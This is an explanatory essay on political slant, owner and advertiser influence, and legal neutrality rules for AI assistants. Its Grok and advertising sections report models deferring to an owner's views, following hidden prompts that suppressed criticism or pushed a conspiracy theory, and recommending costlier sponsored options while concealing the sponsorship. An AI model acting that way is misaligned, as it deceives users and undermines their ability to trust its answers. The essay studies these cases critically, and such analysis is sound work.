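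Neither company's graders can establish whether ordinary people find the answers fair. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On most questions, participants, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left. A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, which suggests that the companies could easily reduce the problem. But perceived slant is also an imperfect measure, because people may see an accurate answer as partisan if the evidence favours one party.

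### The Los Angeles Times and the Klan

In March 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* added an AI tool called "Insights" to its opinion pieces. The tool labelled each piece's position on a scale from left to right, summarised its argument, and listed opposing views underneath. Journalists did not check the tool's text before it appeared.

One of the pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles where voters had removed Ku Klux Klan members from the city council a century earlier. Among the opposing views, the tool wrote that some local histories had presented the 1920s Klan as a product of white Protestant culture responding to social change rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement. Readers took this as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed the tool's text from the column.

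Arellano thought the sentence was accurate, because people in the area had played down the Klan for decades. The tool's output also said that these accounts minimised the threat. The tool's main mistake was where it put the sentence. It would have been useful history in a paragraph about how the city remembered its past, but listing it among views opposed to a column against the Klan made it look like a credible opposing view.

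OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would not have required an opposing view here. Askell and Carlsmith ask for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking, and no serious moral disagreement about the Klan remains. Due weight would have led to the same result. The *Los Angeles Times* had instead promised its readers opposing views on every eligible piece, which left no good way for the software to report that it had nothing worth adding. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives has a mild version of the same defect if a developer treats it as a target, because responses earn credit for mentioning the other side even when that side has no case.

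The tool might have worked better if an editor had chosen which columns needed a reply. That would have taken little work, since a newspaper publishes only a few opinion pieces a day. An AI company answering millions of questions can't have an editor make that choice each time, so its model has to make it.

### Whether slanted assistants change minds

Several experiments suggest that slanted answers influence people, which would make balance more than a courtesy. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They gave each person either an unmodified chatbot or one secretly instructed to lean left or right. In one task, people discussed obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end, and then gave their opinions. In another, they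 played a mayor dividing money among four public services.

People who used a slanted chatbot tended to shift their views toward its position, even when they belonged to the other party. Those who knew more about AI shifted somewhat less, though the link was weak. The study used obscure topics so that participants would not arrive with firm views. The results therefore apply poorly to debates about abortion, but fairly well to a reader who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar local ballot measure.

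A chatbot can have a political slant that nobody intended. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots over five exchanges. The Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points, although the researchers had not asked the chatbots to persuade anyone.

Researchers have also tested deliberate persuasion on a larger scale. In a *Nature* paper from December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues told a chatbot to argue for Kamala Harris, and it moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that chatbots were most persuasive when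 their answers were dense with factual claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These studies put people in conversations they might never have started, and most measured opinions soon afterwards. Outside an experiment, people can close the chat or read something else. The effects per person are also modest, but a small push in the same direction across a very large number of people could decide a close election. Askell and Carlsmith use this argument to justify Claude's reticence. They write that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

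If AI systems persuade people mainly through factual claims, as Hackenburg's finding suggests, an assistant that never states an opinion can still sway people through the facts it chooses. One description that Anthropic has trained Claude on includes the wish that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". A model could satisfy that wish by hiding its slant, but readers would be worse off than if it stated its opinion openly, because they can't allow for a slant they don't know about.

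### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that AI can't be politically neutral because people choose the training data, the instructions and the words, and every choice helps somebody. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal alien" refer to the same person, but each phrase is associated with one political side. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either if it leaves a false rumour uncorrected. The political centre also differs between countries, so an answer on gun ownership that seems moderate in Texas would seem extreme in Britain.

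They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. These include having a model decline to answer, avoid taking a position, present several reasonable views, or disclose its slant. A company can also treat every user by the same rules or explain how its system works, and society can rely on many assistants with different leanings. Each approach has drawbacks. Declining to answer is the safest way to avoid influencing anyone, but the user learns nothing, as when Copilot refused to discuss the Frosta case.

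Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a testable standard called "maximum equal approval". Under this standard, an AI's answer to a controversial question should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on both sides. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Stray rejects training an AI to leave people's beliefs unchanged, because it would have to lie to anyone the truth might persuade. He also thinks accuracy is not enough, since true facts can mislead.

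Suppose a company tests three answers about a carbon tax:

| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 55% |
| B | 65% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 40% |

Answer A has the highest average approval, at 70 percent, but it fails because the left approves of it much more than the right does. Answers B and C both meet the requirement of equal approval, and B wins because more people on each side approve of it.

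A standard of equal approval can fail when one side rejects the facts. If 90 percent of the left but only 40 percent of the right would approve of an accurate account of global warming, a company could equalise the numbers by making the account vaguer, which would be false balance. Stray partly avoids this problem by asking people whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, not whether they agree with it. Some sceptics might accept that an answer had described their case properly even if it also said that the evidence was against them, but others would not. The standard therefore works best for disputes about values, and it needs a rule that well-supported facts stay in an answer however many people disapprove.

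Defenders of even-handedness can accept much of what Fisher and colleagues say, because even-handedness depends on how a model treats different users and doesn't require a neutral midpoint. A librarian with strong opinions can still help a socialist and a libertarian equally well. Anthropic has turned this idea into instructions for Claude, which Fortune reports include using neutral terms, avoiding persuasive rhetoric and passing an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that the people who hold it would recognise it as their own. Audiences who want impartial news have reason to like this approach, and so do US federal agencies, which now have neutrality rules for the AI they buy.

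This is the strongest case for a duty of balance, because such a duty can be met. But it covers only part of what editors do. The librarian fetches books that others request, whereas an assistant summarising the day's news decides what to mention. To make those decisions, a company still needs something like due weight, and people willing to defend their judgement of what the evidence supports.

Others would prefer assistants that openly take sides, as newspapers may. An assistant that announced its leanings would be more honest than one with a hidden bias, and competition between several would stop any single company from setting the terms of public debate. Both companies already allow for this. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude should generally let businesses change its political defaults, and most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that developers and users can override. A conservative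 magazine could therefore offer its readers a conservative assistant.

The experiments give some reason for caution, since slanted chatbots shifted the views of people in the other party. Participants in Fisher's experiment weren't told about the slant, however, so it didn't test how well a clear label would protect them. A plurality of assistants also helps only if people use more than one, or at least choose deliberately. Most people will use whichever assistant came with their phone or office software, and are unlikely to study its politics first.

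Britain's split between partisan newspapers, which people choose, and impartial broadcasters, which reach everyone, offers a workable model. On that model, a general-purpose assistant should be balanced unless its user decides otherwise, and a product built for one political audience may take that audience's side if it says so prominently. Both would have to get the facts right. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity, which fits the rule for general-purpose assistants. Outsiders would find it hard to tell if the company broke that promise, since a few words in those instructions can change how a model answers everyone.

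## Influence by owners and advertisers: Grok and ChatGPT

A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation to shape the assistant's answers. It can set the tone, determine when the assistant searches, and name sources to trust or avoid. A newspaper owner who wanted that kind of control would have to rely on reporters and editors to carry out an order, and they might argue, leak it, or quietly ignore it. A new line in a system prompt takes effect without anyone's cooperation and can reach every user at once.

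Grok is a good test of whether editorial independence from owners applies to AI assistants, because three incidents in 2025 showed outsiders how Elon Musk's company xAI controlled it.

### Three incidents at xAI

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt found the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this briefly stopped Grok from naming either man as a prominent spreader of misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who made the change without approval, thinking it would help, and who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI said that Musk had not been involved, and it removed the line after users pointed it out. Users could find the line only because xAI let people see the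 prompt. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed* notes that some of xAI's rivals did not.

On 14 May, Grok started telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Musk, who grew up there, had often posted about this conspiracy theory. Gizmodo quotes xAI as saying that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff responsible.

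This time xAI went further, promising to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review and to monitor Grok constantly. IT-Online reported that the company also began publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was the cause.

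The third incident came in July. xAI had just told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered the complaints that followed. Then xAI released Grok 4, and people noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving an opinion. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it produced a table of arguments from both sides despite the word limit.

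The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model connected xAI with Musk, its owner, and so looked for his views when asked for an opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

None of this proves that Musk ordered anything. Platformer points out that Grok has often contradicted him, including on immigration, and Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test that November. But independence depends on safeguards as well as an owner's intentions, and xAI's safeguards were poor. By xAI's own account, one employee could shield Musk from criticism without asking anyone, and three months later someone could still insert a political message. A high average score for balance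 doesn't rule out such changes, because a test built on 150 general topics would probably miss an instruction about one man.

The July incident has a precedent in ordinary newsrooms. In the 1950s Warren Breed found that reporters learned their paper's policy mostly without anyone stating it. Grok's searches had a similar result, which shows the limits of publishing a system prompt. Readers of a published prompt can spot a crude order like the one in February, but they can't see what the model learned in training or easily confirm that the prompt is the one in use.

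The problem continued after the July fix. In November 2025, users posted answers in which Grok rated Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke such replies. He may have been right, but the published instructions were not enough to tell.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Sharon Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). OpenAI's test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults using the free version or the cheap "Go" subscription. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI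 extended them to 89 countries in October.

OpenAI's main promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is that advertisements do not change ChatGPT's answers. The company labels them as sponsored and displays them apart from the answer. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to advertisements. At launch, OpenAI ruled out placing them near sensitive subjects such as health or politics, and it let free users turn them off in return for fewer messages a day.

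OpenAI also keeps its advertising system technically separate from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matches, while a separate language model interprets the chat and proposes candidate ads. Awan, an OpenAI executive quoted by Search Engine Land, said that the model writing the answer has no information that an ad is present unless the user asks about it.

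This resembles the arrangement at a well-run newspaper, where the advertising department can read the news pages to decide which ads to sell beside them but has no say in what reporters write. This separation blocks the most obvious kind of influence, but the company still has a reason to care which conversations people have.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, a 2026 paper, describes how OpenAI sells ad space through an auction that weighs bids by relevance and charges the winner according to the second-best offer. In a typical auction of this kind, a hotel that bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2.0, and a hostel that bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 2.7. The hostel wins and pays about $2.22 a click, just enough to match the hotel's score. Advertisers will bid most when someone is close to buying, so OpenAI would earn more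 from a model that steered conversations towards purchases, even if the model never favoured a particular brand.

In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) compared OpenAI's advertising launch to Google's 25 years earlier. He was suspicious because OpenAI had reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". OpenAI also said in the same statement that its answers would always remain independent, so the loophole concerns the advertisements more than the answers. But an advertisement's format matters too, because readers can recognise a box at the bottom of a page more easily than a suggestion inside a paragraph.

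### What outsiders have tested

In August 2026, Emma Lurie and three colleagues published the first large independent audit of ChatGPT's advertisements. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

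Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods saw more advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of seeing one, which compounds to nearly two-thirds lower odds over a difference of $50,000. The researchers could not explain the pattern and did not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people. Still, if advertising ever began to affect answers, people with less money would probably be the most exposed, especially since anyone can avoid advertisements by paying for a more expensive plan.

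The audit established that the advertisements looked separate, but it is harder to check whether the answers were independent. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users without access to OpenAI's training data and methods can't tell whether the company has subtly tweaked answers to favour a product. Auditors could partly check this by comparing free accounts that show advertisements with free accounts that have turned them off. Suppose ChatGPT names an advertiser in 20 percent of answers without advertisements and in 22 percent with them. An auditor would need about 6,500 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, which is well within the scale of the audit by Lurie and colleagues.

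Even that comparison would miss a bias built into the model, because both groups would receive the same slanted answers. To find such a bias, auditors would have to track how often ChatGPT recommended a company before and after it started advertising, and compare the results with those for similar companies that never advertised.

Experiments on other set-ups suggest why OpenAI's separation is worth defending. Researchers at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35 percent of the time without the advertisement and 47.6 percent with it, according to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026). They mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9 percent of the free-text answers the researchers examined. The models mostly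 switched between appropriate treatments, so a doctor who checked an answer would usually have found nothing wrong with it.

According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), advertising shifted the drug recommendations of Google's models by more than 20 points and those of OpenAI's models by between 3 and 18, with no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. These results came from a simulation. In ChatGPT itself, the model is not supposed to have access to advertisements unless the user asks about one. The advertisement then presumably becomes part of the conversation and could influence later answers.

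A company could also influence recommendations on purpose. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a line to the system prompt suggesting that models give priority to sponsoring airlines, and had a user ask for a flight. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an equivalent one. Of 23 models, 18 recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in about half and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent).

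Many models also failed to disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, which sided with the user more often than most, left it out 98 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 89 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues showed that a mild suggestion in the system prompt, the same kind of text that the xAI employee edited in February 2025, can be enough to influence a model's answers. They did not find that any company gives its assistant such instructions.

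Users can partly defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the experiment and found that a short request for a comparison table sharply reduced sponsored recommendations in twelve models. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask for the table.

Advertising can also reach an assistant through the tools it consults. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examined more than 100,000 public servers that supply information to AI systems through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Few carried advertisements, and most of those advertisements were links that earn the server's operator a commission. None had all five kinds of disclosure the study looked for, which included a "sponsored" label and the advertiser's identity. Anthropic has promised that Claude will stay free of advertisements and that advertisers will not influence its answers. To keep the second promise,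 Anthropic has to refuse to sell advertising space and also guard against paid content in what Claude reads.

### Deals with publishers

AI companies also have financial deals with news organisations they cite. In December 2023 OpenAI signed a deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Politico*, that lets ChatGPT summarise the group's articles, including some behind a paywall, with links to the originals. In May 2024 the trade magazine *Adweek* reported on a pitch in which OpenAI offered partner publishers priority placement in ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI favoured a source for commercial reasons, it would owe readers an explanation, just as an editor would.

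These deals do not guarantee accurate sourcing. When the Tow Center tested attribution in March 2025, ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, although the paper's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI.

It is harder to establish whether the deals change which outlets an assistant cites. Counting citations would mislead, because publishers without a deal often block AI companies from their websites, so assistants can't read their articles to cite them. A better test would track a publisher's share of citations before and after it signed a deal, and compare the change with that of rivals that had no deal but allowed access throughout.

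Preferring a licensed source isn't always a fault. The Iowa dailies that relied on a single Associated Press wire also printed what they had paid for, and nobody considered that bribery. But their readers could see the agency's name on the story. An assistant could similarly label sources whose publishers have a contract with its maker. These contracts can also influence newspapers, since one that relies on OpenAI's fees has a reason to cover OpenAI less critically.

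### Safeguards that newspapers use

Newspapers protect their independence partly by having different people handle advertising and news. The Society of Professional Journalists asks its members to keep the two distinct and to label sponsored content prominently. OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT follow this model closely, though its practice may differ.

Protection from owners is rarer and weaker. When Rupert Murdoch bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981, the British government made him promise to let the editors control their papers' political line, and not to appoint or dismiss an editor without the approval of independent directors. Harold Evans, who edited *The Times*, resigned a year later and accused Murdoch of breaking those promises. The government released Murdoch's company from them in 2022.

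An AI company could adopt a similar charter. One named person would be responsible for how the assistant handles public affairs, and the owner alone could not dismiss that person. Any instruction that mentioned the owner, an advertiser or a political figure would need approval from someone outside the owner's control, and the company would publish the instruction and the reason for it. xAI's review rule of May 2025 is a small step in this direction, but everyone who applies it works for Musk. Evans's experience suggests that a charter won't stop a determined owner, though it does give an editor a specific rule to accuse the owner of breaking.

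### Whether an owner may set the line

One could reply that xAI's owners may set its editorial line, just as newspaper owners may. In February 2025, the month of the first Grok incident, Jeff Bezos announced that the opinion pages of *The Washington Post*, which he owns, would defend personal liberties and free markets. Many journalists objected, and the opinion editor left, but Bezos had the right to make the change.

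This is a good argument against a legal ban and a defense of assistants with open political leanings, but it doesn't justify what happened to Grok. Bezos announced his policy under his own name and applied it to opinion, so readers could allow for it or cancel their subscriptions. The February instruction to Grok concerned evidence, and it protected the owner. xAI called the change a mistake rather than defending it as company policy, and after the May incident it appealed to its "core values", so it had accepted some duty of independence.

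Disclosure would have helped. *The Washington Post* routinely reminds readers that Bezos owns it when it reports on Amazon, the company he founded. Grok could include a similar notice whenever it answers a question about Musk. That would help ordinary users far more than a file on GitHub that few will open. But a user who knows that Grok ignores certain sources still doesn't know what those sources contain. Disclosure is therefore enough when a system leans to one side on matters of opinion, but not when it withholds facts.

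The same limit applies to advertising. A label works well on an ad in a box below the answer, because the user can skip the box without missing any of the answer. It is less reliable when the ad is part of the answer itself. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that people struggled to spot advertisements in a chatbot's replies. Even a traveller who notices the word "sponsored" beside a flight will not learn from it that an equivalent flight costs half as much.

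## Neutrality and prominence required by law

A charter for an AI assistant would restrain the owner only if somebody enforced it, most obviously the state. The Fairness Doctrine, a legal rule on balance, applied to American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order setting conditions for the AI that federal agencies buy. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the country's 16 states, has covered search engines, social networks and television menus since 2020.

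| | Fairness Doctrine | US order on "woke AI" | German treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Radio and television stations | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Large search engines and social networks, and providers of television menus |
| What they must do | Cover controversial issues and air contrasting views | Supply truthful, politically neutral models | Explain their ranking and not discriminate against news outlets; on menus, make public-value content easy to find |
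| Who judges | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | The agency that buys the model | State media authorities |
| What happened | The FCC dropped it in 1987 | Agencies apply it, some in softer wording | Regulators applied it to AI answers in July 2026 |

### The Fairness Doctrine and scarce frequencies

The US fairness doctrine required a station to give some of its time to controversial issues of public importance and to offer a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The station did not have to give each side equal time, and it could choose who spoke for the other side. A stricter rule gave the target of a personal attack the right to reply on air.

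In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk in which an evangelist attacked the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, and the station refused. The Supreme Court upheld his right to the airtime in *Red Lion* (1969), mainly because frequencies are scarce. Two stations that use the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so the government has to license one and reject the other, which has an equally good claim to speak. The government may therefore make the licensed station share the frequency, and the public's interest in hearing a range of views matters most.

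Five years later the Court decided *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the newspaper case that Volokh and Falk rely on. The *Miami Herald* had opposed Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, and refused to print his replies. Florida's law gave him much the same right that Cook had won, but the Court struck it down without mentioning *Red Lion*. In 1969 the justices had dismissed as speculative the broadcasters' warning that stations would avoid controversial subjects, but in 1974 they thought editors might well avoid controversy.

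A market with a few AI assistants looks more like Miami's newspaper market than like the airwaves. Assistants are few because they are expensive to build, and the Court didn't accept high costs as a reason to regulate newspapers. Assistants don't interfere with each other as radio signals do, and users can switch between them as easily as between search engines. The majority in *Moody v. NetChoice* likewise gave no weight to the size of social media companies. Even for radio, the economist Ronald Coase objected to the scarcity argument in 1959, arguing that nearly everything people use is scarce and that a market could allocate frequencies as it allocates land.

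The default assistant setting on a phone is probably the closest equivalent to a scarce broadcast frequency, since only one assistant can answer when someone presses the button. But the natural remedy is to make the default easy to change, which would not require anyone to supervise the answers.

### Whether the doctrine discouraged controversy

A duty to give away airtime makes controversial programmes more expensive. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, describe it as a tax on controversial speech. Suppose a station can fill half an hour with a programme about a local strike, which earns $600 from advertisers, or with music, which earns $500. If there is a one-in-four chance that someone will win a free half-hour to reply, displacing another $500 of music, the strike programme is worth

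$600 − 0.25 × $500 = $475.

The station plays music, and listeners hear neither side of the strike.

To find out whether this happened, Hazlett and Sosa looked at what radio stations broadcast after the FCC loosened its controls on radio programming in 1981 and abandoned the doctrine in 1987. A version of the research published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, reports that news and other informational programming "increased dramatically immediately after controls were ended". In *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998), they drew lessons from this history for internet regulation.

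The timing fits their explanation, but other changes also encouraged talk radio. Music was moving from AM to FM, where it sounded better, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a national talk show. Conservative hosts dominated much of the new talk radio, so more talk did not necessarily mean more points of view. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the doctrine discouraged some controversial programmes, but much weaker evidence that listeners heard a wider range of opinion after it ended.

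In 1985 the FCC reviewed whether the fairness doctrine was still constitutional and whether it had a "chilling" effect. *Freedom, Broadcasting, and the Public Interest*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another group that favours deregulation, quotes the FCC's conclusion that the many voices in the market now served the public's interest in diverse views. It also quotes the Court's caveat in *Red Lion* that it would reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce "the volume and quality of coverage".

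The Court never did. In 1987 Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC dropped the doctrine that August. According to Magarian (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 1989 on policy grounds and did not rule on the constitutional question. The personal attack rule, which Cook had relied on, lasted until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to abolish it.

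While the doctrine was in force, most complaints failed. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) discusses one reason, which is that unfairness was hard to prove. A station could balance one programme with another, so a complainant had to know what the station had broadcast over weeks or months. Paired prompts would make it easier to prove that an assistant is unfair, provided the regulator and the company agree on which pairs are fair.

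Politicians also used the doctrine against their critics. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute examines two cases of what it calls bipartisan abuse, and argues that vague public-interest standards give officials leverage over political speech. The journalist Fred Friendly later revealed that Cook, whose demand for reply time led to *Red Lion*, had been working with the Democratic National Committee, which was encouraging people to demand reply time from right-wing stations.

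An assistant can avoid a controversial issue by refusing to answer, as Copilot did when NRK asked about the Frosta case, much as a station could by playing music. The Fairness Doctrine also required stations to cover controversial issues, though the FCC mostly left that to their judgement. If a law required assistants to be balanced but didn't require them to answer, refusing would be the easiest way to comply.

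### Truth-seeking and neutrality as conditions of sale

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) applies only to AI that the government buys. It starts from the premise that Americans will rely on AI to learn and to follow the news, and that ideology built into a model distorts its answers. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" of these ideologies. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as Vikings and America's founders, in its images.

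The order sets two conditions. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. This condition is close to an editor's duty of verification. "Ideological neutrality" means a model must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

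That December, the budget office explained how to apply these conditions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by its director, Russell Vought, lets vendors comply mainly by handing over documents. Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and bias tests, including those that use pairs of political prompts. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

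Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) said that the memo reads like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts, and that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order. On the legal site Lawfare, Hickok (2026) complained that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The memo also doesn't tell agencies to publish the vendors' documents or the complaints they receive, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly agencies apply it. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

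### From a strict draft to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, first proposed stricter terms. Vought had restated the neutrality rule without mentioning DEI, but GSA's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored the reference. The draft also left out the exception for judgements that users request or can see, so a model that openly declared a political standpoint could have broken the rule. The government could test a model at any time with benchmarks it did not have to reveal. If an agency ended a contract because the model wasn't neutral, the vendor would have to pay the reasonable costs of removing the model.

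Baker Botts objected in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. Under some state laws, companies are expected to test whether their AI treats demographic groups differently, and a federal official might regard the same tests as ideological. Contractors that resell other companies' models had a practical complaint. A trade coalition quoted in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) said that its members generally "cannot" guarantee a model's neutrality. A small newspaper that publishes summaries from a model it can't change is in the same position.

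GSA conceded much of this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the new clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may now suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

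The next day the Pentagon issued guidance built on the principles that GSA had mostly deleted. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance describes compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory and gives contracting staff adaptable sample wording. A company that sells the same AI model to a civilian agency and the army may have to meet two versions of the same order.

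### Whether the government can judge neutrality

Critics fear that a government will call its own views neutral and its opponents' views ideology. The order invites this suspicion because the only dogma it names, DEI, is one that its author campaigned against. Its definition of DEI also includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official in the housing department asks a model why lenders reject black applicants more often than white ones. A truthful answer would discuss incomes, credit records and research on discrimination. If the vendor fears that someone will report the research on discrimination as DEI, it may train the model to omit it, and the neutrality rule will have made the answer less truthful. This could happen without any official complaining, just as radio stations chose music before any listener demanded a reply. A later president could issue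 a similar order against different dogmas.

The revised GSA clause reduces the danger but does not remove it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that testing models for bias is hard to criticise, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, also a digital rights group, thought an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor", but with less room than under the earlier drafts.

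The order's stated justification is that the government is acting as a customer. On this view, officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but have an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. This argument works well for tools that agencies use themselves. A chatbot that explains pensions on a government website represents the government, and citizens of every party pay for it. Similarly, a public library can refuse to buy a slanted encyclopaedia without censoring anyone.

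The defence is weaker if the condition changes what everyone else gets. A company could satisfy the government with a system prompt for federal customers, which would leave its public assistant unchanged. Or it could retrain the one model it sells to everybody, which may be simpler. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make charities declare their opposition to prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS, because the condition controlled what they said outside the programme. That case concerned grants, so it is only a rough guide to conditions on purchases.

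Secret tests make the suspicion worse, because nobody outside can check whether they penalise slant in both directions. The government could publish its questions after each round and write new ones for the next, so vendors could not train their models to pass.

### What Germany requires of search engines and feeds

The German treaty regulates "media intermediaries", services such as search engines and social networks that select and present other people's journalism. It doesn't require any company to be neutral, but intermediaries must disclose, in plain language, the main criteria they use to choose and rank content and how much each one counts. They must also not discriminate against news outlets, which mostly means not systematically departing from those criteria without good reason.

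Suppose a search engine announces that it ranks news by relevance and freshness. It would break the rule if it consistently ranked a newspaper low because the paper was suing it, but probably not if small papers ranked low because they publish less often, unless the criteria themselves unfairly obstruct some outlets. The duty is owed to publishers rather than readers, and is close to the one Adam Raff wanted for Google. A feed ranked purely by engagement could comply if the company disclosed that it ranks this way.

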